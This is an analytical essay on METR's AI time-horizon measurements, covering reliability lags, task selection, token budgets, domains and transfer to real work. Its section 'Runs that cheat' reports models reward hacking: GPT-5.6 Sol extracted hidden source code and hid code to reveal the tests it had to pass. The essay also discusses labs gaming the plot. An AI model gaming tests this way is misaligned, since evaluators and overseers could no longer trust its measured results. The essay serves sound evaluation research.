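Ord made the same calculation at the seven-month pace and rounded the lags to one, two and four years. Under a constant hazard, each extra nine of reliability beyond 99% adds log₂10, or about 3.3, doublings. That takes about two years at the seven-month pace and one year at the new one. These delays are substantial, but because horizons grow exponentially, they are much shorter than you might expect from the 70-fold gap between the 50% and 99% horizons.

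The lag stays constant only if r does, and early evidence suggested that r was roughly stable. Ord cites doubling times from METR's original study of 213 days for the 80% horizon and 212 days for the 50% horizon, with a margin of about 40 days on the latter. METR still describes the two trends as very similar and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar path.

For the leading models since then, the gap has widened. The GPT-5 figures come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong.

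| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Lag in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 1/4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 1/5.5 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 719 minutes | 70 minutes | 1/10 | 3.4 |

Between the first and last rows, the 50% horizon doubled 3.6 times and the 80% horizon 2.2 times. Taken literally, these figures mean the 50% horizon doubled every three months and a bit, and the 80% horizon about every five months. A forecast that applied the 50% doubling time to the 80% horizon would have overestimated its growth that year.

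Three models are not much evidence of a trend, and METR changed both its task suite and its fitting software before it estimated the last row. The Opus 4.6 ratio is also sensitive to failures on short tasks. Erasing the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes cut its 50% horizon to nine hours and nearly doubled its 80% horizon to over two hours, so the ratio went back to about a quarter. How much weight those failures should get depends on how the estimate will be used. They distort the estimate of what the model can do on a 12-hour task, but they matter to someone who wants to delegate ten-minute tasks.

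METR derives the 80% horizon from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so a change at one end of the curve affects the other. As METR noted in January, doing better on the very long tasks that an agent solves only 20% of the time can *lower* its 80% horizon, because the fitted curve gets flatter. The agent would appear less reliable without having got worse at anything. If all models share one slope, the 80% horizon is always about a fifth of the 50% horizon, and the two doubling times are equal by construction. The matching doubling times from 2025 therefore show only that the fitted slopes had no clear trend.

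### Why nobody can yet measure a 99% horizon

METR could avoid these arguments about curves by directly measuring the task length at which an agent fails one time in a hundred. It would need enough tasks around that length to count the failures.

METR's January note estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 independent tasks without a mistake, so a perfect score would be just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. With 50 tasks, the same agent would get a perfect score 61% of the time. TH1.1 has only 228 tasks across all lengths.

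Measuring higher reliability also requires tasks varied enough to include the unusual cases that would make an agent fail in actual use. Repeated runs of the same tasks would not add such cases, and even three hundred versions of one spreadsheet problem could miss them all.

Faulty tasks also matter more when the required success rate is higher. If 2% of the tasks in a suite have broken scoring or impossible instructions, even a flawless agent scores 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon is zero. METR says the share of such errors would have to be far below 1% to measure a 99% horizon. The 15 tasks it removed in its January revision, mostly for faults of this kind, were about 9% of the original suite. Those faults have a modest effect on a 50% horizon but would make a 99% horizon meaningless.

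The tasks would also have to be very short, because current agents reach 99% only on short tasks, if at all. METR notes that such tasks are harder to design and harder to time reliably. Research cited in METR's March note suggests that even humans fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time.

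## How does the choice of tasks and models shape the trend?

METR picks tasks that a program can score rather than a random sample of the work people do, decides which runs count as successes, and fits its trend line to models that were the best when they came out. Any of these choices can make the horizons longer or shorter, but the doubling time changes only if the choice helps or hurts newer models more than older ones.

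### Which tasks get in

METR wants tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Most of them involve software, and Rein gave three reasons for this in the interview with Filan. METR worries most about AI that speeds up AI research, for which the important skills are programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI developers also concentrate on these skills, and they are easier to score automatically than, say, short stories.

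These requirements leave out much of what makes office work hard, such as finding out what you are supposed to do. One of Rein's colleagues would not call any of METR's tasks messy, because they all come with instructions and a scoring program. Agents do worse on messier tasks, so the horizons are longer than they would be on a random sample of work.

METR also selects for difficulty. In METR's January note, Kwa writes that it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years, and that this could introduce a bias even though METR tries to be equally fair to humans and models. Among tasks that take a person ten hours, for example, designers have little use for those that AI already does easily or those that look hopeless for the next decade. They keep tasks that today's models fail and the next few generations will probably pass. This makes today's models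 look a little weak and their successors strong, so the trend is too steep for a while. Nobody seems to have measured the size of the effect.

Faulty tasks can make horizons too short. In November 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and reviewed many of the failed runs of an earlier version of the model. Seven tasks turned out to be ambiguous or to assume tools that the agent lacked. Removing them raised the model's horizon by 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same percentage, so the comparison between the two hardly changed. But METR reviewed only failures, so it would have missed faulty tasks that were too easy.

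### Training on what a program can score

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell which attempts succeeded, so any task with an automatic scorer can be used for training. Kwa points out that to get scorable tasks that didn't overstate real-world performance at all, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the ones AI companies build for training, which is hard.

Newsroom America reports that this kind of training has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Progress on measured tasks could therefore be faster than progress on other work.

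This training affects the slope because older models had much less of it. Suppose, for illustration, that it made Claude Opus 4.5's horizon four times as long on tasks a program can score as on otherwise similar work that no program can score, and that GPT-4 had no such advantage. Between those models, the horizon would then have doubled six and a half times on the scorable tasks but four and a half times on the other work, where the doubling time would be 7.1 months instead of 4.9. If the advantage stayed at a factor of four after that, the two horizons would again grow at the same rate.

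Rein agreed that METR may be overestimating AI for this reason, but he replied that the training methods may be general. If so, developers could extend them to other kinds of work fairly easily once they had a commercial reason to.

### The case that laboratories can game the plot

The December 2025 LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* argues that a company could lengthen its models' measured horizon by training them on the topics METR tests. Most of METR's tasks are secret, but the HCAST paper describes the topic of every task in that collection. Around the two-hour mark, most are machine learning problems or "capture the flag" contests, in which the solver has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. A company could generate practice problems on those topics or buy them from a data vendor. The suite had so few tasks of about that length that solving one or two more would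 visibly change the result.

The post includes no accusation that anyone does this to improve their place on the plot. OpenAI has openly targeted cybersecurity and machine learning engineering in its Codex models, presumably because customers want those skills. But readers can't tell from the plot whether a company trained a model to serve its customers or to score well on METR's tasks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet may show the same effect in reverse. It passed almost 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, yet METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task that takes two to four hours. There were only six of those tasks, mostly from cybersecurity contests. The post speculates that Anthropic had held back on cybersecurity training because the skill is dangerous. If so, a safety policy shortened the measured horizon of the best model at the time.

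METR keeps tasks secret as its main protection against models memorising the answers. It asks developers in the listings of its public tasks not to train on them, and Anthropic said that it had not. Most models kept similar horizons when METR left those tasks out, with Claude Opus 4.6 the main exception, which is decent evidence that models are not reciting memorised answers. Secrecy doesn't stop a company from training a model on the same topics. A model trained to break into systems really does get better at it, but it would be a mistake to expect the same improvement in accounting.

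Gaming is a poor explanation for the trend as a whole. The horizon doubled nearly eleven times between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all before METR published its plot in March 2025. To keep it doubling through targeted practice alone, companies would have had to find new and longer tasks to target every few months. The post is a much stronger argument against ranking individual models, or against inferring a change of pace from a year of data that depends on so few tasks.

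### Runs that cheat

Before METR calculates a horizon, it checks the model's runs for reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitor built on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs, and the reviewers judged that 14 were reward hacking. In an earlier test, the same monitor had caught 95% of known cases.

METR counts a confirmed cheat as a failure. The 14 runs with confirmed cheating were about 4% of the total, but counting them as failures cut the model's horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

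The decision mattered far more seven months later, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its simplest scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass.

| Treatment of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
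|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | — |

METR considers none of these measurements robust. The first and last rows differ by more than four and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the November 2026 rate.

None of the rules for scoring cheating is satisfactory. Counting cheats as successes rewards a skill the task was not meant to test. Dropping them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. Counting them as failures, the usual rule, assumes that the agent could not have done the task honestly, which must sometimes be wrong. If newer models cheat more, this rule will shorten their horizons more than those of older models and make the trend look too slow. Cheating that METR misses has the opposite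 effect. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts can change how often a model cheats, so adding one sentence to the instructions might change a model's measured horizon by hours.

### Scaffolds

METR mostly uses two scaffolds. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe adds more stages before each action: one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. The agent then takes the best-rated action. METR chooses between scaffolds by trying the model on a small development set, separate from the tasks that determine its horizon. A scaffold can favour some models over others, since Opus 4.5 seems to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

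Programmers usually run these models in the companies' own products, Claude Code and Codex. In February, METR (2026) tested whether the models do better in those products than in the ReAct and Triframe scaffolds, and found no significant difference. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of resampled task suites, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%.

The products are designed for users who keep checking in, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. METR's versions of the two products were somewhat rough, and extra prompting might have helped moderately. Still, there is little evidence here that METR's own scaffolds limited the models' performance.

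### Token budgets

Each run also has a limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In the February tests, METR allowed 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. When METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with a limit of 32 million, the preliminary horizon barely changed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with the same 32 million limit, gained only modestly from tokens beyond the first 5 million.

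The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got a very different result on cybersecurity tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the 80% horizon of the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. The technology site The Decoder reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the higher limit and 67 to 91 days at the lower one.

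The disagreement is probably due in part to when the tested models were released. AISI found that extra budget rarely helped until about November 2025, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models can benefit from 10 to 50 times the usual budget. METR ran its checks on models from November 2025 or earlier, so the results provide little evidence about later models.

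AISI's low limit was also far below METR's, and its tasks may benefit unusually from large budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, describe cybersecurity runs in which the agent learned whether it had succeeded, which makes it much easier to benefit from further attempts. They too found that newer models usually scored higher at large budgets across mathematics, software and other subjects. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, AISI found that every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

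A fixed limit affects the longest tasks first. AISI compared the human time for 211 of METR's tasks and 78 of its own with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve them. The number of tokens rose roughly as

tokens ∝ (human time)ᵃ, with a between 0.7 and 1.0

Under this rule, a task twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. If the token limit stays the same while horizons grow, more and more runs will hit it, and the measured doubling time will be too long.

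### Paying more for a longer horizon

Comparing last year's best model at 2.5 million tokens with this year's at 50 million would mean counting the effect of a 20-fold larger token limit as progress. In AISI's data, the higher limit alone multiplies the current best models' horizon by seven, or nearly three doublings. A customer with a fixed amount to spend on each task would see slower growth than this comparison suggests.

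Whether long tasks become too expensive for AI depends on how fast token use grows with human time. When Filan asked about this in September 2025, Rein estimated that METR's longer runs, at about 8 million tokens, cost at least ten times less than a skilled person. If token prices did not change, that advantage would stay the same on longer tasks with AISI's exponent of 1.0, but would grow by about 23% each time the task length doubled with an exponent of 0.7.

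AISI's rounder figures are less encouraging. It estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. Taken literally, the thousandfold increase between a minute and an hour means that token use grows with task length to the power of about 1.7, so AI would eventually cost more than the person. AISI's fitted range is better evidence than these orders of magnitude, but it counts only the cheapest successful runs, and a customer also pays for the failures.

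A reader of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests checking whether the cost of running the models is doubling faster than the horizon. If it is, part of the trend depends on a rise in spending that can't continue for long.

### Which models make the line

METR fits its trend only to models that had the longest horizon when they were released. This excludes many models that, Rein notes, are weaker but faster to run. The trend shows what the best available model can do, and it would look the same if the other models had stopped improving. Fogelson and colleagues showed that the horizons of cheap and expensive models can grow at different rates, so a company that plans to use a cheap model needs a separate trend for models at that price.

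Fitting the trend only to record-setting models also favours estimates that are too high by chance. Suppose three companies release equally good models, and random error typically makes each estimate too high or too low by a factor of 1.4. On average, the highest of the three will be about a third too high. The trend includes that estimate but leaves out any lower one that comes after it. The real effect should be smaller, because errors on a shared task suite tend to go in the same direction. But it has probably grown as estimates have become noisier and more companies have begun competing for the record, which would make the trend slightly too steep.

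Some strong models are missing from the trend. An evaluation usually takes METR at least one or two weeks, and METR doesn't have the capacity to test every release. It also publishes a horizon only when it is confident in the estimate, which tends to exclude models that are too capable for the task suite to measure and models that often cheat, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. These gaps make recent growth look slower than it was.

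The public series also leaves out models that companies have not released. In its worst-case forecast for OpenAI in November 2025, METR assumed that the company might have had an equally capable model in internal use 60 days before release. With a doubling time of 110 days, a 60-day delay would make the best internal model's horizon about 1.5 times as long as the best public model's. A constant delay leaves the doubling time unchanged. But if the delay grew by 110 days over two years, the public series would show 5.6 doublings while the internal models' horizon doubled 6.6 times.

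## Does the trend hold for other kinds of task?

Horizons have grown exponentially in nearly every domain where METR has measured them, but they are far longer in some domains than in others. Some kinds of work have no meaningful horizon. Most of the evidence comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), which estimates many models' horizons on nine existing benchmarks, mostly from results that others had already published.

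### Getting a horizon from a published score

METR's usual method requires knowing how long each task takes a person and how each agent did on each task. Most benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, and few of their makers have timed people on the tasks, so METR had to find other sources for the human times. For GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it used time estimates from experts. For OSWorld, where agents operate desktop programs by looking at the screen, it used the lengths of recorded demonstrations and added 38% because people completed only 72% of the tasks. For the programming contest problems in LiveCodeBench, Thomas Kwa relied on rough memories of preparing for job interviews: 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one.

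Some of the benchmarks are multiple choice, so METR added the chance of a lucky guess, c, to its success curve:

p = c + (1 − c) × σ(β(log h − log t))

The chance of guessing correctly, c, is one in four on a question with four options and one in a thousand on the AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

If a benchmark reports separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, METR can estimate both the horizon h and the slope β. A single overall score isn't enough for this, so METR used the average slope from its own software tasks and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score. With that slope, the odds of failure rise about 1.8-fold each time task length doubles.

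On an invented benchmark with equal numbers of 5-, 20- and 80-minute tasks and no guessing, an agent with a 40-minute horizon should succeed on 86%, 65% and 35% of them respectively, or 62% overall. METR would therefore convert a score of 62% to a horizon of 40 minutes. The method becomes less reliable at high scores. A score of 93% implies a horizon of about 11 hours and a score of 96% about 21 hours, even though the longest task takes 80 minutes. The estimate depends just as much on the borrowed slope. If the log odds of success fell twice as fast with each doubling of task length, a score of 93% would imply a horizon of only about three hours.

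METR tested the shortcut on its own software tasks, for which it already had horizon estimates. The shortcut's estimates were always within a factor of two of the originals and usually within 25%. On LiveCodeBench, the shortcut overstated the growth rate because the actual slope there is much steeper than the borrowed one.

### What METR found

| Kind of task | Main sources | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
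|---|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | METR's own suite, LiveCodeBench, MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA Diamond | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving | — | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | Not meaningful | — |

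METR's software tasks were in the middle of the top group, with horizons of about 100 minutes that had doubled about every four months since 2024. This is decent evidence that METR did not happen to pick unusually fast-moving tasks. Mathematics had similar horizons, and on Mock AIME they doubled about every three months. METR saw no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

The software horizons in the table are long out of date, since Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. METR repeated the 40- to 100-fold gap for computer use in its January 2026 note, but took it from the 2025 study. The gap therefore describes models from early 2025, not current ones.

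Poor clicking seems to explain part of that gap. More than 75% of the 550 failures examined in the OSWorld paper involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the model had planned the right steps. But agents also had short horizons on WebArena, where they read a web page's underlying structure instead of a screenshot, so poor clicking is probably not the only cause.

Horizons vary even more outside these benchmarks. In the January note, Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, roughly a sixtieth of its horizon on METR's software tasks. At the other extreme, the 2025 study cites Tamay Besiroglu's remark that chess engines plausibly have horizons of years. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

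### A fixed delay or a growing one

A domain can trail software because its horizons are shorter or because they double more slowly. These have very different consequences.

A domain with shorter horizons but the same doubling time reaches any given length after a fixed delay, as horizons at high success rates do. In March 2025, the horizon for computer use was about one-fiftieth of the horizon for software. A factor of 50 is about 5.6 doublings, so if both horizons keep doubling every four months, computer use will lag software by about 23 months, which agrees with METR's own estimate of about two years.

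If the other domain has a longer doubling time, the lag grows. With doubling times of 4 and 20 months, the slower domain falls another 16 months behind with each doubling. The table projects both cases. The slow domain's starting horizon is an invented value, set equal to software's.

| Months from start | Software (doubles every 4 months) | Computer use (same rate, 50 times shorter) | Slow domain (doubles every 20 months) | Computer use behind software by | Slow domain behind software by |
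|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 minutes | 2 minutes | 100 minutes | 23 months | 0 |
| 20 | 53 hours | 64 minutes | 3.3 hours | 23 months | 16 months |
| 40 | 1,707 hours | 34 hours | 6.7 hours | 23 months | 32 months |

Computer use starts with a much shorter horizon than the slow domain but overtakes it after about 28 months. Anyone who ranked the domains by their starting horizons would therefore have guessed wrong about which would trail in the long run. The gap in hours doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because it grows in both. Computer use starts 98 minutes behind software and ends up more than 1,600 hours behind, even though its lag in calendar time never grows.

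METR's only clear example of a slower rate is self-driving, with a doubling time of 20 months, and the data for it are crude. METR used crowdsourced reports of how far Teslas travel before the driver has to take over, and converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. It then multiplied the average time between interventions by ln 2, or 0.69, which gives the 50% horizon if the hazard rate is constant. Drivers may turn the system on only where they expect it to work. The data also cover only Tesla, and METR thinks Waymo, which doesn't publish comparable data, is probably far ahead, so the estimate may not reflect self-driving technology in general.

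Self-driving is the only domain in the study where METR's data came from real-world use instead of a benchmark, and it had the slowest growth. One noisy case can't establish a pattern, but METR raises the possibility that people build benchmarks in domains where they expect progress soon. A survey of benchmarks would then overrepresent fast-moving domains. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly don't test.

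METR also had very few domains with short horizons, so it could not tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. That matters for forecasting automation, which may depend on whichever necessary skill improves last.

### Tasks that have no horizon

A horizon only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. So METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, the odds of failure rose by less than 28% with each doubling of task length.

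Time horizons are not a useful measure for questions about videos, because video length was only weakly related to difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the short videos average one minute and the long ones 45, its odds of failure rose by only about 15% with each doubling of video length. Extending that trend would put the 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes of video, far outside the data. It would be unreasonable to conclude from this that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, could do 16 hours of human work.

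One possible explanation was that long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage. To check, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench's 3,000 questions, which are labeled with how much of the video a viewer needs to see to answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the confidence interval included zero. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes about as many steps to answer as one about a short video. People can also skip through footage, so a video's length isn't a good measure of how long a person needs to answer.

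Price didn't work as a substitute for time either. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance programming jobs with real prices. The success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with price, even though a job that pays more should generally take an engineer longer. This surprised METR because the jobs resemble other software tasks on which length does predict success. In January 2026 Kwa still had no explanation. The result is a warning against converting a horizon in hours into the dollar value of jobs an AI can do.

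The relationship between task length and model success can also disappear as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 Turbo did clearly worse on questions that took experts longer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did not do much worse. Once models answer most questions correctly, their remaining failures may be due more to odd or faulty questions than to length. METR left out individual models for which the relationship was too weak.

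Even among METR's own software tasks, human time hardly predicts difficulty for AI on tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian therefore recommend reading any horizon alongside a plot of AI difficulty against human time, particularly when researchers propose a new horizon benchmark or add longer tasks to an old one.

### Other horizon series

The creator of WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning problems, wrote *WeirdML Time Horizons*. In one problem, a model has to write a program that learns to recognise a shape among scattered points. The benchmark has some support from METR, but its tasks and human times are separate from METR's.

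Its creator couldn't afford to time human researchers, so four language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher without AI help would need to reach each of five scores, from 25% to 95%, on every problem. The rest of the method is close to METR's.

| Model | Release | Horizon on WeirdML | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 24 minutes | 4–51 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.9 hours | 1–3.5 hours |
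| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6.2 hours | 4.2–10.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 14.5 hours | 8.6–24 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 37.7 hours | 22–62 hours |

Across ten record-setting models, the doubling time was 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8. This is close to METR's fits on different tasks, which give 4.3 months on TH1.1 and 5.4 months on TH1 for models since 2023, nearly the same period.

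The horizons themselves are much less trustworthy. The four language models' estimates of how long a task takes a human sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The benchmark's creator also estimated times for three of the problems, before seeing the models' estimates. The creator's estimates were a third of the models' for a score of 25% and an eighth for a score of 95%. Adjusting all the times to match the creator's estimates cut the horizons by a factor of 3 to 8 and lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months. The doubling time changed because the disagreement was larger for longer tasks.

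Better timing might not fix another problem. GPT-5 had a shorter horizon for reaching high scores than for reaching low ones, so two tasks that take people the same time could differ systematically in difficulty for AI. The creator suggests that a high score on one problem may need one clever idea and little code, while a modest score on another may need a lot of routine code. A person might spend ten hours on either, but an AI would find the routine code much easier.

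WeirdML doesn't show the acceleration that METR found after 2024. Its horizon doubled about every 3.8 months from GPT-4 to o1-preview, and about every 6.5 months from o1-preview to Opus 4.6. GPT-4's horizon is very uncertain, but there is no sign of a speed-up even at the top of its interval. When Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration, only the second version of WeirdML didn't show it. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models work on WeirdML without external tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The second version also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest change.

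The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, horizons doubled faster than in METR's tests even at the lower token limit, which supports the idea that progress is fastest on checkable work.

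### Work that calls for judgment

METR's November 2026 report also covers tasks with no answer key. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of them, both relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet the same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both results can be true if a design can pass METR's bar and still not be worth running. According to Faisal, no design was good enough for METR to use in its research, which fits this reading. But neither account explains where METR set the bar, so "borderline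 above" is best read as a sign of improvement, not as evidence that the designs were useful.

The improvement has no doubling time, because "clearly below" and "borderline above" are positions on an ordinal scale. A model could move from one to the other through a small or large change in ability.

The philosophy task was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which METR (2026) had used in September to evaluate Opus 5.5. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* to test reasoning about questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether utilitarianism is true. They had experts rate arguments instead of conclusions, since people who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree that a particular objection to it is weak.

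The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique on how central its target was, how successfully it attacked that target, and whether it was correct and clear, then gave it an overall score. A model rates the same critiques, and one way to grade it is to check how it orders each pair of critiques of the same text. If it orders a pair wrongly, it gets a penalty equal to the difference between the experts' overall scores. For three critiques that the experts scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a model that swapped the top two would get a penalty of 0.4, which averages 0.13 over the three pairs.

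One of the texts is an argument meant to derive a moral duty from pure facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all her beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated the strength of this critique at 0, 0 and 0.1, since the premise only describes what someone believes, but Claude Opus 4 rated it at 0.9. The experts gave full marks to a different critique, which located the hidden "ought" in the premise that all her beliefs are true.

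An expert takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short text. So models with horizons of many hours on software can still fall short of people on a task this brief. Something other than length makes the task hard, and a longer horizon on software is weak evidence of when models will master it.

Among the models that Cooper and colleagues tested in 2025, the generally more capable ones rated arguments better. Letting a model reason before it answered usually didn't improve its ratings, even though reasoning models are the most likely cause of the faster growth in METR's task horizons.

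Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so a model's low score may partly reflect disagreement with one person's philosophical judgment. But a model could also score fairly well just by recognising writing style, because the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong, while those written by language models were disproportionately weak.

METR had seen a similar gap between software tasks and tasks that require judgment earlier in the year. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In November, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 but limited the claim to verifiable tasks.

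Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work, according to Newsroom America. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more research. Matt Putz, who contributed to the METR report, expects trends on open-ended tasks to remain hard to establish. METR has only a few such tasks, and each result depends on people's opinions of the work.

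## Does a longer horizon carry over to real work?

METR's tasks are easier to hand to an agent than most paid work. They come with clear instructions and a scoring program, and the agent doesn't need background knowledge or colleagues.

Missing context may matter most. If insiders are 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers, as in METR's small comparison of maintainers and contractors, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work by someone who already knows the code. An employer who takes "12 hours" to mean a day and a half of an experienced employee's time would overestimate the agent by a factor of several, even if METR had measured the horizon perfectly.

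In METR's January note, Kwa points out that none of METR's tasks involves a back-and-forth with a person. So if an AI had a three-year horizon, we couldn't tell from these tasks whether it could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or someone who works entirely alone.

### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much such differences matter. They scored their longer tasks for "messiness", giving one point for each of 16 features, such as irreversible mistakes, an environment that changes while the agent works, and real-time coordination with others. The tasks averaged about 3 points, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

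Agents did worse on the messier tasks than length alone would predict. But their success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, so messiness seems to shorten horizons without slowing their growth. This is decent evidence that the doubling time carries over to work that scores five or six points for messiness. Kwa and colleagues had no tasks that scored twelve. Witkin argues more broadly in *Against the METR graph* that METR's test isn't designed well enough for a measure that so many people treat as a bellwether of AI progress.

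### Code that passes the tests

Automated scoring covers only what its author thought to check. In 2025 METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from large open-source software projects. It ran the project maintainers' tests on the agent's code and also had a person review each piece of work as a whole. The code passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the code was good enough to add to the project as it stood, usually because of missing tests, poor documentation or low code quality. METR estimated that fixing code that had passed would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time people had needed to do the tasks from scratch.

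METR followed this up in 2026 with SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues that also uses a project's own tests to decide success. Maintainers reviewed AI-written code changes as if deciding whether to accept them, and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. That figure allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, which METR estimated by showing them human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. But the agents got only one try, while a human contributor would normally read the reviewer's comments and fix the problems, so the study is better evidence about how far to trust a test score than about what agents could get accepted after revision.

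Rejections on this scale would shorten a horizon a lot. Suppose an agent passes the tests on half of all two-hour tasks and a reviewer rejects half of those passes. Only 25% of its attempts are then usable. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, an agent has a 25% success rate on tasks about six times as long as its horizon. If reviewers rejected half the passing work at every length, the agent would have no 50% horizon by their standard, because even if it passed every test, only half its work would be usable.

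### Agents inside OpenAI

The best data on real work come from AI companies, which can see what their own researchers ask agents to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) covers the company's research organisation. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

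OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration*, explains how the company assessed these tasks. An AI agent reviewed the sessions, classified each outcome and estimated how long a person would have taken, but nobody timed people doing the tasks. OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. In the earlier data from that report, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so a success rate that counts only unaided work should be considerably lower than one that allows help.

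Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking on a training run but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The odds of success differ by a factor of 11. If both kinds of task took people equally long, that would correspond to roughly a 40-fold difference in horizon on a curve about as flat as the October one below. A single real-work horizon for OpenAI is therefore an average over very different jobs.

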